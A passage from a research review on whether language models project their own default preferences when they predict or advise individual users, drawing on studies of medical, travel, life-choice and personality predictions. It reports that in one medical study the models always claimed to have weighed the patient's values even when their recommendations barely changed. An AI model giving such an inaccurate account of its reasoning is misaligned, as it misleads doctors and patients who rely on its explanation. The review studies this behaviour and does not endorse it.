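Advice also differs from prediction. A model might correctly predict that a user would give to the local animal shelter and still recommend a malaria charity, because the user asked where the money should go. If the model's ranking of charities reflected odd values, its advice would be biased, but its prediction would still be correct. Advice and prediction are harder to separate when an assistant donates for a user without asking, since it may use its own ranking as a guess about the user's wishes. To test this, researchers could show a model a user's past donations to recipients the model ranks low, then ask both where the user should donate next and where the user would.

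A model's defaults can also affect choices when the user didn't ask for its judgment. In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.5 to pick at random from 100 leisure activities. How often it picked each activity correlated at 0.82 with its rating of how much it liked that activity. The researchers note that the ratings may instead reflect what the model considers good for the user, but the picks weren't random under either explanation.

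### Predictions that make people too kind

Idealized predictions of real people are closer to the error we would expect if models gave their own preferences as the user's. The Russian news report *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, from CNews, describes a study in *IEEE Access* by researchers at St Petersburg State University and two other institutes. They interviewed 645 people, who then filled in questionnaires covering 38 measures of personality, values and attitudes. Five language models predicted each person's answers from the interview.

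The models tended to overrate people's kindness and honesty. They underrated narcissism, Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), psychopathy and how much people cared about possessions. CNews gives the direction of these errors but not their size. The models did better on traits that come up fairly directly when people talk about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion, than on hidden anxiety or ideas about fairness.

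Companies train their models to be kind and honest, so one would expect projection to produce this pattern. But people may also present themselves as kind in an interview and admit to less flattering traits on a questionnaire. A model that treated the interview as accurate would then make the same errors without projecting. Human readers could help distinguish these explanations by predicting the questionnaire answers from the same interviews. If their predictions are as flattering as the models', the interviews are probably the cause. Researchers could also have each model fill in the questionnaires without an interview, then check whether its errors about people lean towards its own scores on all 38 measures.

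*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) found similar errors when a model predicted participants' decisions. In one scenario, the police have a suspect but too little evidence. The model consistently predicted that participants would strictly follow procedure by releasing the suspect and continuing the investigation, but participants chose more cautious responses or ones that depended on the situation. In another scenario, the model predicted solutions that met every obligation at once, while participants picked a single practical option.

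The researchers link these errors to trained assistants' known tendency to give cooperative, responsible answers that follow the rules. This is the closest evidence so far that models project their own preferences onto real individuals. Confirming it would require having the same model answer the scenarios without an interview, then showing that its errors match those answers more closely than they match the participants' most common choices.

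### When users say what they want

If a patient has said what matters to them, a model has less reason to rely on its default. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Sanjay Basu measured how much such statements change a model's medical recommendations. He used two cases, a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Each case came with either one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. Each of four models made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

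| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

The models always wrote that they had taken the patient's values into account, even when the recommendation hardly changed. A doctor who reads this therefore learns little about whether those values affected the recommendation.

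Basu divides each shift by four points, the full length of the scale, which gives scores of 0.13 to 0.27. These scores make the shifts look too small, because most of the statements come in opposite pairs. If one statement moves the rating all the way up and its opposite moves it all the way down, the two shifts average only two points. The models' average shifts were between a quarter and just over half of that maximum.

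Nobody knows how far the models' recommendations should have moved, because no patient or doctor supplied a correct answer. A statement about side effects may be a poor reason to change the treatment of chest pain. The experiment also had only two cases, ran each combination once, and relied on the models' ratings of their own recommendations. It does show that models start from different defaults, which a test for projection requires. If a patient's statement alone determined the recommendation, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet would make similar recommendations for that patient despite starting 1.5 points apart. If most of that gap remained, their defaults would still be influencing the result.

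Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive on the chest-pain case. Making it list the patient's values before it reasoned slightly reduced the average shift. Making it disclose its default before and after reading the patient's preferences raised the share of shifts in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%. With so few cases, both changes could easily be due to chance.

A travel study gives a more detailed picture of what a default contains. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two hotel rooms for a user in 240 pairs. From the choices, they estimated how much weight each model put on each feature and on the price:

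willingness to pay = weight of the feature ÷ weight of one dollar of the price

They compared the results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with a 2015 study of people's preferences for rooms in a Hong Kong hotel.

| Feature | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 264 | 116 | 511 |
| Club access | 437 | 849 | 1,349 | 1,874 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 439 | 712 | 1,616 |

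People valued the view most, while all three models' figures were highest for club access. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a point of reference, since an average from one hotel can't show what any particular user should pay. The models' figures also depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed the description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's figure for club access fell from 1,874 to 864. So part of the default preference reflects how much the hotel writes about a feature.

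The models departed from these defaults when they were given information about the user. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two did so in more than 95% of pairs. For a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the test cost more than HK$3,200. The estimate is so high because price barely affected Gemini's choices for this traveller.

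This is the opposite of projection. A model that projected its own preferences would have kept paying for the student's club access, at least when it cost little extra. A two-sentence description of the user was enough to nearly replace the model's default preferences with those of an extreme version of a student or business traveller. The descriptions were blunt and the users were invented, so the study can't show how often this would be wrong for real guests. But it suggests that researchers should check both for predictions that stay too close to the model's default and for predictions that overshoot the user's actual preference.

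### Defaults that match the average person

The models' default preferences for hotel rooms differ from what people want on average, but their defaults may be much closer for more important choices. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave 2,907 Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story described someone's work, income, family, health and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 choose between the same pairs as if it were a person.

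The researchers report correlations. Because each story was about equally likely to be chosen, the correlation equals the share of choices that agree minus the share that disagree, so one can convert it to agreement:

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The story that most people prefer | 71% |
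| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |

GPT-5.4 had no information about the people whose choices it matched. It matched them more often than another person's choice did, mainly because it answered more consistently and usually picked the story that most people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it picked the more popular story in 86% to 92% of pairs, but the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be 100%.

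Using this default for everyone therefore scores well. Hoch defended projection on the grounds that one's own answer is useful evidence about other people, and this argument applies even better to a model whose answer is nearly always the majority's. But the default gives the wrong prediction for people who disagree with the majority. After allowing for careless answers, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair, 20% of people truly prefer the less popular life. GPT-5.4 didn't do meaningfully better when given each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, with or without their answers to eight questions about their attitudes. The researchers say they can't establish whether a model can reveal an individual's preferences.

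When GPT-5.4 is wrong about someone in that 20%, the error could come from projection or from stereotype, since both usually lead to the same answer. In a model trained on human writing, the two may not be separate processes. Pairs where the model's default differs from the majority's choice would help tell them apart, but each pair in this study had only about 1.5 answers on average, too few to show directly which story most people preferred.

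When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did. Researchers could therefore create pairs of lives where most people choose the shorter, richer one and GPT-5.4 chooses the longer one. If GPT-5.4 then predicts that people whose earlier choices favoured income will choose the longer life, the majority answer can't explain the error.

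A model's default answers can also be closer to some groups' answers than to others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings from 23 openly available models with people's ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. With no information about the rater, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Adding a demographic profile often widened this gap by moving predictions closer to majority groups' ratings and further from minority groups' ratings. The study compared distributions of ratings within groups, so it doesn't show whether the models projected their own preferences onto any individual.

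*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested predictions for individuals, using models trained on other participants' choices between political proposals. The models predicted college-educated participants' choices more accurately than other participants' choices. This could be because the models' default answers are closer to college-educated people's views, or because those participants answered more consistently.

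### Tests of false consensus

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) repeated a 1977 experiment to test four language models for the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how common one's own choices are. In one story from the experiment, a supermarket customer must decide whether to sign a release that lets the store use their comments in an advertisement. The researchers told the model which option it had chosen, then asked it to estimate how many people would agree.

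Claude 3 estimated that 61% of people would sign when the prompt presented signing as Claude's own choice, and 35.5% when it presented refusing as Claude's choice. This gap of 25.5 points was larger than the 18.3 points in the original human experiment. The gap was 8.3 points for GPT-4 and 40.5 for Mixtral, an open model. Each model showed a significant gap in three of the four stories, though usually a smaller one than people did.

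Choi and colleagues assigned the choices because the experiment needs some participants on each side, and the models, playing 40 different students, nearly always gave the same answer when free to choose. GPT-4 picked the same option for all 40 students in three of the four stories. An assigned choice may simply work as a hint in the prompt about what is normal, but the researchers report finding the effect with free choices too, when a model's answers were split.

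Even with free choices, the experiment tests a model's estimate of what the public would do. A model could overestimate how many people would sign and still predict correctly from someone's history that this person wouldn't. The four models are also from 2024 or earlier. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) has rebuilt the 1977 experiments for AI agents, which makes it easier to test newer models. It tests whether agents can stand in for human participants, so it scores a model higher for showing the same effect as people.

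Nobody seems to have published a test that separates projection from stereotype in a language model's predictions of real individuals. The Columbia mega-study has the data for a first attempt: people's answers to its new questions, the predictions of their full twins, and the same model's answers when it had no information about the person. The full twins' answers were closer to the no-information answers than to the person's own. Projection would produce this result, but it would also occur if the no-information answers were just good guesses at the average.

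Researchers could select the questions on which the no-information answer differs clearly from the average human answer, then look at people who gave neither answer. If the full twins' errors for these people lean towards the no-information answer, that would be evidence of projection. The same pattern could appear if the model misunderstood a question in the same way both times, so repeating the comparison with other models whose defaults differ would help.
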